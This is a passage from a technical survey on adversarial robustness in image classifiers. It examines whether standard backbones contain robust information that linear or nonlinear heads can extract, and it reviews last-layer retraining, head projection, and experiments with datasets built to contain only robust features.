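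A weak attack on the cleanly trained head seems a more likely explanation than poor optimisation or the mismatch between cross-entropy and accuracy. The same evaluation gave 18.3% robust accuracy for a backbone trained with labels but no adversarial images, while Kim and colleagues measured 0.08% for the same method. A cleanly trained head on well-separated features can also produce very large scores, which would weaken PGD's gradient. In the CLAF paper, increasing the number of PGD steps to 100 made almost no difference, but the evaluation didn't include AutoAttack.

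*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) gives some theoretical support for the advantage of adversarial pretraining by analysing a simple network whose inputs are mixtures of a few underlying features. If adversarial pretraining makes each hidden unit respond to just one of these features, a head trained on clean data for a new task is robust. Clean pretraining has optimal solutions for which the new head is not robust, but the proof doesn't rule out other clean backbones that support a robust head.

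Fan and colleagues argue that the linear head is also the more practical test of robust pretraining. Adversarially finetuning the whole network updates every weight, which gives up much of the benefit of starting with a robust backbone.

### Projecting the head onto selected directions

A head can also be made somewhat more robust without any further training. Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Feature Inference*, take a finished network and remove parts of its last layer's weights. They compute the matrix $\Sigma$, the average of $f(x)f(x)^\top$ over the training images, and its eigenvectors $u_i$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. These are perpendicular directions in feature space, and $\lambda_i$ is the average squared size of the features along $u_i$. Each direction gets a score for each class $c$:

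$$\mathrm{score}_c(u_i) = \lambda_i\,(w_c \cdot u_i)^2$$

They keep the $K$ highest-scoring directions for each class, usually with $K$ equal to the number of classes, and collect them all in a matrix $\tilde U$. The new head has weights

$$\tilde w_c = \tilde U \tilde U^\top w_c$$

This is an ordinary linear head on a frozen backbone, so its robust accuracy can't exceed $A^*_\varepsilon(f)$. Its weights are restricted to projections of the original weights, and it adds no computation at prediction time.

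The scores don't measure how an attack moves the features. Singh and colleagues prove a lower bound on robust usefulness by assuming the same maximum sensitivity in every direction. This makes the attacker's term the same for every projection, so the ranking depends only on how much each direction contributes to the clean predictions. They show this when they prove that the selected directions are also the most informative. A direction that is very useful on clean images and very easy to attack would therefore get a high score. The method should help mainly when the attacker exploits directions that contribute little to clean accuracy.

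The tests used ResNet-18 networks for CIFAR-10 and 40-step PGD at 8/255. IAT is a version of adversarial training that also uses blended images, and the C&W network was trained on attacks that use the C&W loss.

| Backbone training | Clean accuracy, before → after | Robust accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.28 → 88.53 | 1.02 → 4.35 |
| PGD | 83.53 → 83.22 | 42.20 → 43.29 |
| IAT | 91.86 → 91.26 | 44.76 → 46.95 |
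| C&W | 85.16 → 84.91 | 40.12 → 42.33 |
| TRADES | 81.22 → 80.68 | 51.93 → 53.50 |

The projection raised robust accuracy by 1 to 2 points on the adversarially trained backbones, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On the standard backbone, it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 7 points, and robust accuracy remained below the constant-prediction floor.

The true gains could be larger. When Singh and colleagues attacked the projected networks and tested the original networks on the resulting images, the original PGD network's accuracy fell to 34.80% and the original C&W network's to 3.92%. Both figures are far below those from direct attacks on the original networks, so the direct attacks were too weak. The projected C&W network still scored over 42%, but that figure may also overstate its robustness.

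The gains are smaller under AutoAttack. On eight published adversarially trained models for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with $K$ equal to the number of classes, accuracy changed by −0.02 to +1.50 points. Some of these figures can't be right either, since one model scored 53.42% under AutoAttack but only 50.12% under one of the four attacks that make up AutoAttack.

The study also reports gains of 4 to 9 points after temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant. The division can't change any decision, so it can't improve true robust accuracy. For the PGD backbone, the projected head scored 43.29% without temperature scaling and 50.08% with it. The clean accuracies differ by about a point, so the two heads weren't identical, but most of the extra gain probably comes from a less effective attack.

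## What it means for robust information to be present but unused

Under strong attacks, new heads on standard backbones have mostly scored below or barely above a constant prediction. Whether this means that standard features contain no robust information depends on what "contain" means.

### Four senses of "present"

Take two equally common classes, so that a constant prediction is right half the time, and call a classifier robust if its robust accuracy is above 50%. Someone who says that robust information is present could mean any of these:

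- The image carries it: some classifier of the image, of any design, is robust.
- A single feature carries it: one entry of $f(x)$ is robustly useful.
- A linear head can extract it: $A^*_\varepsilon(f)$ is above 50%.
- Some head can extract it: a function of $f(x)$, however complicated, is robust.

A robustly useful feature guarantees that a robust linear head exists. A robust linear head is a robust head, and any robust head combined with its backbone is a robust image classifier. None of these implications holds in reverse.

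Only the step from a single feature to a linear head needs a proof. In the background section's example, $y \cdot f_j$ is 2 on a fifth of the attacked images and −0.25 on the rest, so the feature's sign is usually wrong. But a head can also move its threshold to predict $y=+1$ only when the feature is above 1. It then classifies every image with $y=-1$ and a fifth of those with $y=+1$ correctly, for a robust accuracy of 60%.

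This always works. Let $m_+$ be the average of the lowest values the attacker can give the feature on images with $y=+1$, and $m_-$ the average of the highest values on images with $y=-1$. For a γ-robustly useful feature, $m_+ - m_-$ is at least $2\gamma$. If all the feature's values lie in an interval of length $R$, the robust accuracy averaged over all thresholds in that interval is

$$\frac12 + \frac{m_+ - m_-}{2R} \;\ge\; \frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{R}$$

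and at least one threshold must do as well as the average.

### A two-variable example

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first, $x_1$, equals the label $y$ with probability 0.9 and $-y$ otherwise. The second is $x_2 = 0.1y$, and the attacker may change each number by up to 0.2. On clean images $x_2$ determines the label, but the attacker can set $x_2$ to 0 on every image. Only $x_1$ then carries information about the label, so no classifier can have more than 90% robust accuracy. Predicting the sign of $x_1$ achieves 90%, because a change of 0.2 can't flip that sign.

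Let the backbone output the features $(x_1, 10x_2)$. The maximum-margin head, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training points, uses only the second feature. It is right on 100% of clean images and 0% of attacked ones, since the attacker can move $10x_2$ by 2, from $y$ to $-y$. A head that uses only the first feature is right on 90% of both. Ordinary training tends towards the maximum-margin head when a linear head can separate the classes. However, *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that real last layers had still not reached it after ten times the usual number of steps.

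With non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ and no constant term, the worst attack leaves

$$y\,s = w_1\,(y x_1 - 0.2) - w_2$$

The head is therefore robust on 90% of images if $w_2 < 0.8\,w_1$, and on none otherwise. It classifies all clean images correctly only if $w_2 > w_1$, so no such head with 100% clean accuracy is robust on any image. Adversarial training produces a robust head here, because the adversarial cross-entropy is lowest at $w_2 = 0$ and $w_1 \approx 2.1$, where it is about 0.41, compared with 0.69 for a head with zero weights.

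Now suppose the backbone outputs $(x_1 + 10x_2,\; x_1 - 10x_2)$ instead. Neither feature is robustly useful. The sum has an average $y \cdot f_j$ of 1.8 on clean images, but the attacker can lower it by 2.2. The difference, with its sign reversed, has an average of only 0.2, and the attacker can lower that by 2.2 too. But the average of the two original features is $x_1$, so a linear head still reaches 90%. In general, if $M$ is an invertible matrix, the head $W M^{-1}$ on the features $M f(x)$ gives the same scores as $W$ on $f(x)$. Invertible linear mixing therefore leaves $A^*_\varepsilon(f)$ unchanged, and inspecting a network's features one at a time can miss robust information that a linear head could use.

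Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related looseness in their definitions, under which a useful non-robust feature could be a combination of a robust useful feature and a fragile useless one. They argue that their experiments rule this out as the explanation for their results.

If the backbone outputs only $x_1 + 10x_2$, the robust information is lost. On clean images, this feature is 2 or −2, with the sign of the label, 90% of the time, and 0 otherwise. A head that guesses when the feature is 0 is right 95% of the time, so ordinary probing would rank this feature above $x_1$. But the attacker can change the feature to exactly 0 on every image. In this collision, every head must give all the images the same prediction, so none can exceed 50% robust accuracy.

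A nonlinear head is needed if we add a third number $x_3$, which is 1 or −1 at random, independently of everything else, and the backbone outputs $(x_1x_3,\; x_3)$. The product of the two features is $x_1$, so a head that multiplies them gets 90% accuracy on both clean and attacked images. A linear head can match the sign of $x_1$ for at most three of the four combinations of feature values, so its accuracy is at most 70%.

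| Features | Best linear head, clean | Best linear head, robust | Best head of any kind, robust | Any single feature robustly useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1,\ 10x_2$ | 100% | 90% | 90% | yes |
| $x_1+10x_2,\ x_1-10x_2$ | 100% | 90% | 90% | no |
| $x_1+10x_2$ | 95% | 50% | 50% | no |
| $x_1x_3,\ x_3$ | 70% | 70% | 90% | no |

The linear head in the last row is still above 50%, but it would fall below that if a third of the images in each class were so fragile that the attacker could give them any feature values. Every non-constant head then misclassifies those images under attack. The multiplying head keeps 60% robust accuracy, while the best non-constant linear head keeps 47%, which is worse than a constant prediction.

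The gap can be much wider with many features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, considers images in which each pixel independently equals $y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ otherwise, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.5. With 10,000 pixels, the sign of their sum is right about 98% of the time on clean images. But the sum is typically about 200 in size, and the attacker can shift it by 5,000. A head that reads a single pixel has 51% robust accuracy. Nakkiran proves that the robust error of linear classifiers stays above a fixed constant however many pixels there are. But rounding each pixel to 1 or −1 before adding them undoes the attack and restores the 98% accuracy.

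### From a failed probe to missing information

When an adversarially trained linear head does no better than a constant prediction, we can conclude that the features contain no robust information only if training found nearly the best head, a linear head is enough to extract the information, there was enough training data, and the perturbation budget was fair.

**The head was well optimised.** The adversarially trained heads on standard backbones mostly scored below the constant-prediction floor, so they can't have been the heads with the highest robust accuracy. But even perfect convergence wouldn't settle the matter. Take a feature for which $y \cdot f_j$ is 2 on 60% of images and −1 on the rest, and let the attacker shift it by 1 in either direction. Its sign has 60% robust accuracy. With weight $w \ge 0$ on this feature, the adversarial cross-entropy is

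$$0.6\,\log\!\left(1+e^{-w}\right) + 0.4\,\log\!\left(1+e^{2w}\right)$$

which is lowest at $w = 0$. Negative weights do worse too, so a perfect optimiser returns the zero head. A robust linear head may therefore exist even when the converged loss is $\log 2$.

Mixing can also make a good head harder to find. If the features are $10x_2$ and $10x_2 + 0.01x_1$, recovering $x_1$ takes weights of −100 and 100, and a penalty on large weights pushes training away from that solution.

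**A linear head is enough.** This premise matters for the broader claim that the features lack robust information, but not for the narrower question of whether a new last layer can make the network robust. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present without being linearly decodable, and describes a nonlinear probe that recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes.

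Using the most powerful head available, as some researchers recommend for ordinary probes, can make the test uninformative about how the backbone represents the image. If the head can be any function and the backbone is invertible, the head can reconstruct the image and run an entire robust classifier on it. The test would then measure only what the image contains.

Such a head may also take too long to run. In Nakkiran's other construction, the image contains a string of bits $z$ and a small extra number that reveals the label $g(z)$. The attacker can erase the extra number, so a robust classifier has to compute $g$ from the bits. Nakkiran chooses a $g$ that takes exponential time to compute. Any faster classifier does barely better than guessing under attack, so no practical head can extract the robust information, even though it is present.

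**There was enough data.** Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed two classes whose images follow bell-shaped distributions in $d$ dimensions. They chose the spread so that a single labelled example is enough to learn a linear classifier with 99% clean accuracy. Yet if the number of examples $n$ satisfies

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

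for a certain constant $c$, every learning method has an expected robust accuracy close to 50% or lower. With somewhat more data, a linear classifier can reach 99% robust accuracy. A probe could therefore fail on features that support an excellent head, simply because the training set was too small to identify it.

The head's form also affects how much data it needs. For images whose pixels are 1 or −1, Schmidt and colleagues show that a linear classifier again needs many more examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Thresholding each pixel at zero first removes the need for the extra data.

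Comparing a head's robust accuracy on training and test images helps show whether more data would improve it. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a whole network on CIFAR-10 that classified almost all attacked training images correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, which suggests a shortage of data. If a head's robust accuracy is low even on its training images, more data is unlikely to help, because a head that is robust on new images would normally be robust on those too. Hua and colleagues had only 57 training images per class on Caltech256, for heads with at least 768 weights per class, so a shortage of data is plausible. But heads on robust backbones reached about 50% robust accuracy with the same images.

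A probe's failure is evidence about the backbone only if the image still carries robust information at the attack budget ε. In the two-variable example, a head that reads $x_2$ has 100% robust accuracy for any ε below 0.1. From 0.1 up to 1, the best possible robust accuracy is 90%. At ε = 1, the attacker can set both variables to 0 on every image, so no classifier can exceed 50%, whatever backbone it uses.

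There is little risk that 8/255 is too large a budget for CIFAR-10, since whole networks can reach about 75% robust accuracy there. Testing at too small a budget is also a mistake, because almost any head will keep its clean accuracy. It's more informative to report robust accuracy over a range of budgets, alongside that of an adversarially trained network.

Hua and colleagues' heads did well when trained by the same procedure on a robust backbone, so the data and the budget were adequate and the optimiser worked, at least on those features. This doesn't show that a linear head is enough for standard features, which might store robust information in a form that only a nonlinear head can read. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that when every attempted probe fails, we have strong but defeasible evidence that the information is absent. Researchers have tried few nonlinear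 heads with proper adversarial training on standard image features, so the evidence against a robust linear head is considerably stronger than the evidence against a robust head of any kind.

### From a successful probe to unused information

The conclusion from a successful probe doesn't depend on any of those four premises. If one linear head has 60% robust accuracy on two balanced classes, a robust linear head exists, however it was trained. This conclusion depends mainly on the score being accurate, and gradient masking has already made several high scores on frozen features unreliable.

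The stronger conclusion, that ordinary training taught the network robust information that its original head does not use, requires two further premises.

A successful linear probe doesn't show that training put the information in the features, because an untrained backbone with random weights may also pass the probe. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two hidden variables through such a network. With about 100 features, a linear probe could recover both variables almost perfectly, just as it could from a trained network. Predicting the features from the variables did distinguish the two. In wide networks, the variables explained about 20% of the variation in the random features, but 99% after training with a strong penalty on large weights.

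Their experiments didn't involve attacks, but the same concern applies. If an untrained backbone already preserves a robust property of the image, such as its overall brightness, a robust head may be able to use it. Probing a randomly initialised copy of the backbone and comparing the scores addresses this concern. The control is irrelevant to someone who only wants a more robust classifier and doesn't care where the information came from.

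**The original head doesn't use the robust information.** Barez and colleagues point out that some decodable information may be left over from earlier processing. In the two-variable example, the maximum-margin head gives $x_1$ no weight, so $x_1$ is unused. But a head can also use a robust feature while a fragile one outweighs it.

With weights $(1,\,0.9)$ on $(x_1, 10x_2)$, every decision on a clean image agrees with the sign of $x_1$, yet robust accuracy is 0%. Lowering the second weight to 0.7 raises robust accuracy to 90% without changing any decision on a clean image. So when a new head succeeds, the robust information may have been underweighted in the original head rather than unused, and we can't tell which from that head's decisions on clean images.

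### Where retraining the last layer works

The best evidence that networks can contain useful information but weight it badly comes from spurious correlations, patterns that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) states the hypothesis that networks still learn core features, the ones that define the class, but the last layer puts too much weight on the spurious ones.

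Kirichenko and colleagues test this directly with deep feature reweighting. They train a network normally, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on held-out images with equal numbers from every group (each combination of class and spurious attribute). The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that drives many weights to zero. They fit it on ten random balanced subsets and average the weights.

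Their main test was Waterbirds, the dataset of land and water birds with misleading backgrounds. Its largest training group has 3,498 images and its smallest 56. Retraining the last layer raised accuracy on the worst group from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy, weighted by each group's share of the training data, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network to do well on its worst group, reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair and gender is the spurious attribute, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 46.9% to 88.3%.

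A network can encode the core features even when its predictions don't seem to use them. Kirichenko and colleagues stacked pairs of small images, with an easy digit on top and a harder image below, so that both predicted the label. When the digit predicted the label perfectly in training, the networks got 0% accuracy on their worst group. A new head could still classify the bottom image accurately if it showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but much less accurately if it showed a car or truck.

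Retraining the last layer was also less effective against reliance on texture. When shape and texture conflicted, a standard ResNet-50 classified 21.4% of images by shape. Training a new last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, whereas training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) strongly supports the hypothesis. Accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After each network's last layer was retrained, the scores were 91.1% and 90%. Group DRO's advantage therefore came from its last layer, not from better features. But the paper also found that Waterbirds is a weak test of what a network learns from misleading data, because a ResNet-50 whose features were trained only on ImageNet reached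 88.2% with a new last layer.

To find out why retraining helps, Hill and colleagues varied the balance between groups while keeping the amount of data fixed. They found significant gains only when the held-out images were better balanced than the original training set, and no improvement when the balance was the same. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy after retraining closely tracked that of a whole network trained with the same balance as the held-out images.

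Retraining doesn't remove every spurious influence either. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) reproduced the Waterbirds gain, from 72.86% to 92.55%, in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They then tried a skin cancer dataset in which coloured patches appear only next to benign lesions. Accuracy on malignant lesions without patches rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but accuracy on benign lesions without patches fell from 94.29% to 77.72%. Retraining set 96% of the new head's weights to zero, but some of the features the head still used responded to the lesion in images without a patch and to the patch in images with one.

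These features resemble $x_1 + 10x_2$, which a linear head can correct only if another feature mixes $x_1$ and $x_2$ in different proportions. *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023) reports that removing a spurious feature is difficult even when its value is known for every image, and proposes a learned linear transformation to separate it from the core features. The network may also have learned the core features poorly. According to the theory in *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns them well only if they are much less noisy than the spurious ones.

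### Why the same remedy doesn't stop an attacker

Retraining for worst-group accuracy looks for the head that solves

$$\max_{W,b}\; \min_{g}\; \Pr_{(x,y)\sim g}\left[\,W f(x)+b \ \text{ scores } y \text{ highest}\,\right]$$

where $g$ ranges over the groups, of which Waterbirds has four. The choice of head has no effect on the feature vectors in each group. Waterbirds on land look the same to the backbone before and after retraining, and only their share of the training data changes. A small balanced sample therefore shows the new head what it will face at test time.

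An attacker, by contrast, moves each feature vector to some $f(x+\delta)$ after the weights are fixed, so a sample of perturbations made for the old head may not represent the attacks on the new one.

In the two-variable example, attacking the maximum-margin head on $(x_1, 10x_2)$ turns $10x_2$ from $y$ into $-y$. If we then train a new head on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, the second feature matches the label only half the time, like a background in a balanced dataset. The new head relies on $x_1$ and reaches 90% robust accuracy, so treating the attacked images as another group works here.

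Suppose each image has another fragile number, $x_4 = 0.1y$, the backbone also outputs $10x_4$, and the old head uses only $10x_2$. Changing $x_4$ doesn't affect the old head, so an attack on that head leaves $x_4$ alone, and $10x_4$ still equals $y$ on every clean and attacked training image. The maximum-margin head for these images puts all its weight on $10x_4$ instead of $10x_2$ and gets 100% of them right. The attacker then changes $x_4$ instead, and robust accuracy returns to 0%.

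## Evidence from datasets built to contain only robust features

So far, nobody has found a linear head that gets much robust accuracy out of a standard backbone. One possible reason is that ordinary training can't learn robust features at all. Researchers can test this by removing the fragile features from the training images, training a network normally on the result, and checking whether it is robust.

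### Building the robust dataset

Ilyas and colleagues built such a dataset from CIFAR-10 in four steps.

1. Adversarially train a ResNet-50 at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and keep its backbone, $f_R$.
2. For each training image $x$ with label $y$, pick a starting image $x'$ at random, whatever its class.
3. Change $x'$ by gradient descent until its features match those of $x$:

$$x_r = \arg\min_{z\in[0,1]^d}\; \|f_R(z)-f_R(x)\|_2$$

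4. Add $x_r$ to the new dataset with the label $y$.

The search takes 1,000 steps of ℓ2 length 0.1. The resulting image has nearly the same robust features as $x$, so those features predict $y$ about as well as before. Its other features come from $x'$, which is unrelated to $y$. If $x$ shows a dog and $x'$ a ship, fine detail from the ship may remain in an image labelled "dog", but across the dataset, such detail in "dog" images is equally likely to come from any class. This works only if matching the robust features doesn't change the other features, which Ilyas and colleagues assume.

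They then trained a new ResNet-50 normally on these images and tested it on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard backbone in place of $f_R$. They also tried starting from random noise instead of an image. The table gives accuracy in percent, with budgets measured in ℓ2 norm.

| Training method and images | Clean | Robust, ε = 0.25 | Robust, ε = 0.5 |
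|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Standard, matched to robust features | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| The same, starting from noise | 84.10 | 48.27 | 29.40 |
| Standard, matched to standard features | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |
| The same, starting from noise | 45.60 | 1.50 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robust dataset produced a network with about 48% robust accuracy at ε = 0.25, compared with 4.49% for the original images. Increasing PGD to 2,500 steps or switching to the C&W attack made little difference, though both attacks follow gradients and could miss the same perturbations. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the one used to build the dataset, so the images don't merely encode that network's weights.

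The new network is still much less robust than the one whose features it was meant to learn. Some of the gap comes from overfitting and some from the artificial images. Its robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 was 77.33% on the training images, 62.49% on new images made the same way, and 48.27% on ordinary test images.

The experiment shows that CIFAR-10 images contain robust features and that ordinary training can learn them once fragile features stop predicting the label. It is much weaker evidence about standard backbones. Building the dataset required an adversarially trained backbone, which determined what to keep from each image. Training also updated every layer of the new network, so we can't tell what a new head alone would have achieved.

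The control bears more directly on what standard features contain, and its result is discouraging. Images matched to standard features taught the new network to classify clean images well but gave it almost no robustness. They also tended to look like the starting image $x'$ rather than like $x$, so gradient descent could imitate the standard features of $x$ without making $x'$ look much like it. This shows that standard features are easy to change, but it doesn't quite show that they contain no robust information, because the match is only approximate and some robust part of the feature vector might not have changed.

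### What ordinary training prefers

Real photographs contain both robust and fragile features, and Ilyas and colleagues built another dataset that tests which kind ordinary training relies on. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 image, by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm, until a standard network assigned it to the next class in a fixed order, then labeled it with that class. For example, a picture of a dog might look unchanged but be labeled "frog". Its fragile features are now those of a frog and its robust features are still those of a dog, but both predict the label "frog" equally well because every dog in the dataset has that label.

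A network trained on these images can therefore learn the labels from either kind of feature. On ordinary test images, it will label a dog correctly if it uses fragile features, but as a frog if it uses robust ones. The network predicted the true class 43.7% of the time and the next class 16.2%, so it relied mostly on fragile features, even though the robust ones were just as consistent in training.

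When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed. A network trained on these images predicted the true class only 5.8% of the time and the next class 65.5%. Small perturbations can't change a robust network's features much, so the images contained few misleading fragile features, and ordinary training led the new network to learn the robust ones.

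In one variant, each image was given a random label, so robust features should have almost no correlation with the label. Training on this variant still gave 63.3% accuracy on the ordinary test set. However, perturbing an image towards its random label may add a little robust information about that label. Gabriel Goh tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019) and found a small effect with random labels, but none with the fixed order of classes. The test used simple features, so it might have missed some leakage.

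These results concern the predictions of complete networks. A network that predicts mostly from fragile features might still compute robust ones that a new last layer could use, just as the bird classifiers relied on misleading backgrounds but still computed useful features of the birds.

### The same datasets under four training methods

Li and colleagues tested whether these features are useful to backbones trained in other ways. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, by matching the features of a robust and a standard classifier, respectively. For the non-robust versions, they changed each starting image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5.

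They trained backbones on each version with ordinary supervised learning and with three methods that don't use labels: contrastive learning with SimCLR, masked-image modelling (which learns to fill in hidden patches), and diffusion. They then fitted a linear head to each frozen backbone and divided its clean accuracy by the accuracy from training on the original images. A ratio of 1 would mean that the modified images were just as good for training.

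| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, robust | 0.880 | 0.791 | 0.896 | 0.831 |
| CIFAR-10, non-robust | 0.914 | 0.433 | 0.307 | 0.512 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, robust | 0.880 | 0.775 | 0.691 | 0.861 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust | 0.645 | 0.074 | 0.134 | 0.141 |

The robust images worked fairly well with every method, while the non-robust ones worked well only with supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one training method and aren't useful in general. But these features still have some use outside supervised learning. If SimCLR's accuracy on the original CIFAR-10 images was the 78.5% that Li and colleagues report in another test, a ratio of 0.433 means about 34% accuracy, well above the 10% from guessing.

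Other training methods also have their own non-robust features. When Li and colleagues extracted non-robust features from a SimCLR backbone, training SimCLR on them gave 60.02% accuracy, but supervised training gave only 18.71%. Perturbations made for a backbone trained with one method also tended not to work on backbones trained with another, even with the same architecture.

Their robustness tests used AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They built one robust dataset from an adversarially trained supervised network and another from an adversarially trained contrastive one. The table gives robust accuracy in percent for linear heads trained without attacks.

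| Training images | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked-image | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.00 | 0.22 | 2.33 | 3.41 |
| Robust, from supervised network | 3.52 | 0.23 | 2.73 | 2.54 |
| Robust, from contrastive network | 2.21 | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.19 |

Every score is below the 10% that a classifier would get by always predicting the same class. Training on the robust images instead of the originals raised the supervised scores by a few points at most and slightly lowered the diffusion backbone's score.

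Li and colleagues also repeated the original supervised experiment at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. In the conference version of their paper, the network's accuracy was 15.71% under 1,000-step PGD but only 3.65% under AutoAttack. They concluded that the robust dataset doesn't produce robust networks under any of the training methods, and that a weak attack had probably misled Ilyas and colleagues.

### How well that conclusion holds up

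The best reply is Li and colleagues' own revision of the paper, which changes the AutoAttack score from 3.65% to 18.93%, close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues found with weaker attacks. At an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, the score rises from 0.54% to 12.37%, and the gap between PGD and AutoAttack shrinks to 2 points. Most of the original result for supervised learning therefore seems to hold under a stronger attack. The revision still lists 3.52% for supervised learning in its comparison of training methods, but that entry may be out of date.

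The revision also shows that the result depends heavily on data augmentation, the random alteration of images during training. Adding random flips, crops and colour changes raised robust accuracy in ℓ2 from 8.24% to 20.76%, while clean accuracy rose only from 77.82% to 82.51%. *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?* (Tsilivis, Su and Kempe, 2022) had reported that the robust dataset gives no robustness under AutoAttack, but Li and colleagues point out that Tsilivis, Su and Kempe's training did not use augmentation.

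The revised paper limits its main claim to training without labels, where robust accuracy stayed near zero. It also states that there is no evidence so far that real datasets contain robust features that work across training methods. This is hard to reconcile with RoCL, which learns its features without labels. A linear head on those features still reaches 28% accuracy under AutoAttack at twice this perturbation budget. The images must therefore contain robust information that a backbone can learn without labels, at least when it trains on attacked images.

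The robust dataset might not be enough because its construction leaves fine detail from the starting image in each new image and only makes that detail useless for predicting the label. SimCLR, masked-image modelling and diffusion don't use labels. Fine detail still helps them tell images apart, fill in patches or remove noise, so their training doesn't discourage relying on it. A linear head can discard the detail only if the backbone hasn't mixed it too thoroughly with the robust features. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly, but if it's right, we can infer little from the near-zero scores about whether the dataset contains robust features.

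Adversarially trained heads might also have scored somewhat higher, though such training has helped little on standard backbones.

### Refitting the head on attacked images

In *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran a test closer to a frozen-feature probe. They wanted to know whether their training method, implicit feature modification (IFM), improves contrastive backbones by making them learn more robust features. IFM perturbs the feature vectors during training so that the backbone can't rely only on the easiest features to use.

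For each backbone, they first fitted an ordinary linear head. They then perturbed each training image step by step until the head predicted a randomly chosen class $t$. They put the perturbed image in a "robust" dataset with its true label $y$ and in a "non-robust" dataset with the label $t$. Finally, they fitted a new linear head on one of the two datasets and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues' "robust" dataset, this one consists of attacked images with correct labels and can be built without a robust backbone.

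Heads fitted on the robust dataset did better with IFM than with plain SimCLR. On the non-robust dataset, the two were about equal, averaging 55.5% and 56.7% over four sets of photographs. Robinson and colleagues infer that IFM improves clean accuracy by representing robust features better.

These scores don't measure robust accuracy, because nobody attacked the new heads. The perturbations in the training data don't solve this, since they targeted the old head. As in the earlier example with $x_4$, a new head could get every clean test image right by relying on a different fragile feature, which an attacker could then change.

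A different problem with the non-robust score is that it partly measures how easily training recovers the old head. Each image in the non-robust dataset is labeled with the old head's prediction, so the old head already fits the dataset perfectly. A new linear head on the same features can do well by becoming similar to the old one.

Robinson and colleagues measured robust accuracy in a separate experiment that compared IFM with ACL, a contrastive method that trains on attacked images. ACL had higher robust accuracy, while IFM had higher clean accuracy. They conclude that ACL is the method for adversarial robustness and that IFM helps with ordinary generalisation.

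A more direct test would freeze a standard backbone, fit a linear head on Ilyas and colleagues' robust dataset, and attack that head. None of the studies in this section ran this test. Results from adversarially trained heads suggest that the head would score low under attack, but training it would not require finding the worst perturbations.

### Robust and fragile features that share a pattern

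Datasets built to contain only robust features may also contain fragile ones. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, propose that many fragile features respond to small pieces of the same patterns that robust features respond to. For instance, a robust feature might respond to the shape of a whole dog, and a fragile one to the texture of its nose. An image of the dog rebuilt from its robust features would then also include the nose texture that the fragile feature responds to.

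To test this, they trained networks on Ilyas and colleagues' perturbed images with random labels, so that only fragile features were useful. They then tested these networks on "robustified" test images, made by matching the features of a robust network. If the robustified images had no useful fragile features, the networks' accuracy would be no better than chance. To control for leakage, they also trained networks on the version of the dataset with a fixed order of classes, where robust features are misleading.

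The table shows percent accuracy on test images built from a network trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1/4. ImageNet-9 groups ImageNet photographs into nine classes. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 11.1% on ImageNet-9.

| Network's training data | CIFAR-10, original / robustified | ImageNet-9, original / robustified |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 94.1 / 75.1 | 94.8 / 63.4 |
| Only fragile features useful | 46.8 / 22.1 | 49.2 / 24.6 |
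| Robust features misleading | 21.9 / 12.8 | 38.3 / 21.8 |

The networks that had learned fragile features did better than guessing on the robustified images. The evidence is much stronger on ImageNet-9, where even the control scored about twice the guessing rate, than on CIFAR-10, where the control was less than 3 points above it. So the robust dataset probably contains some useful fragile features, contrary to the assumption behind its construction. This could be one reason networks trained on it are less robust than the network used to build it.

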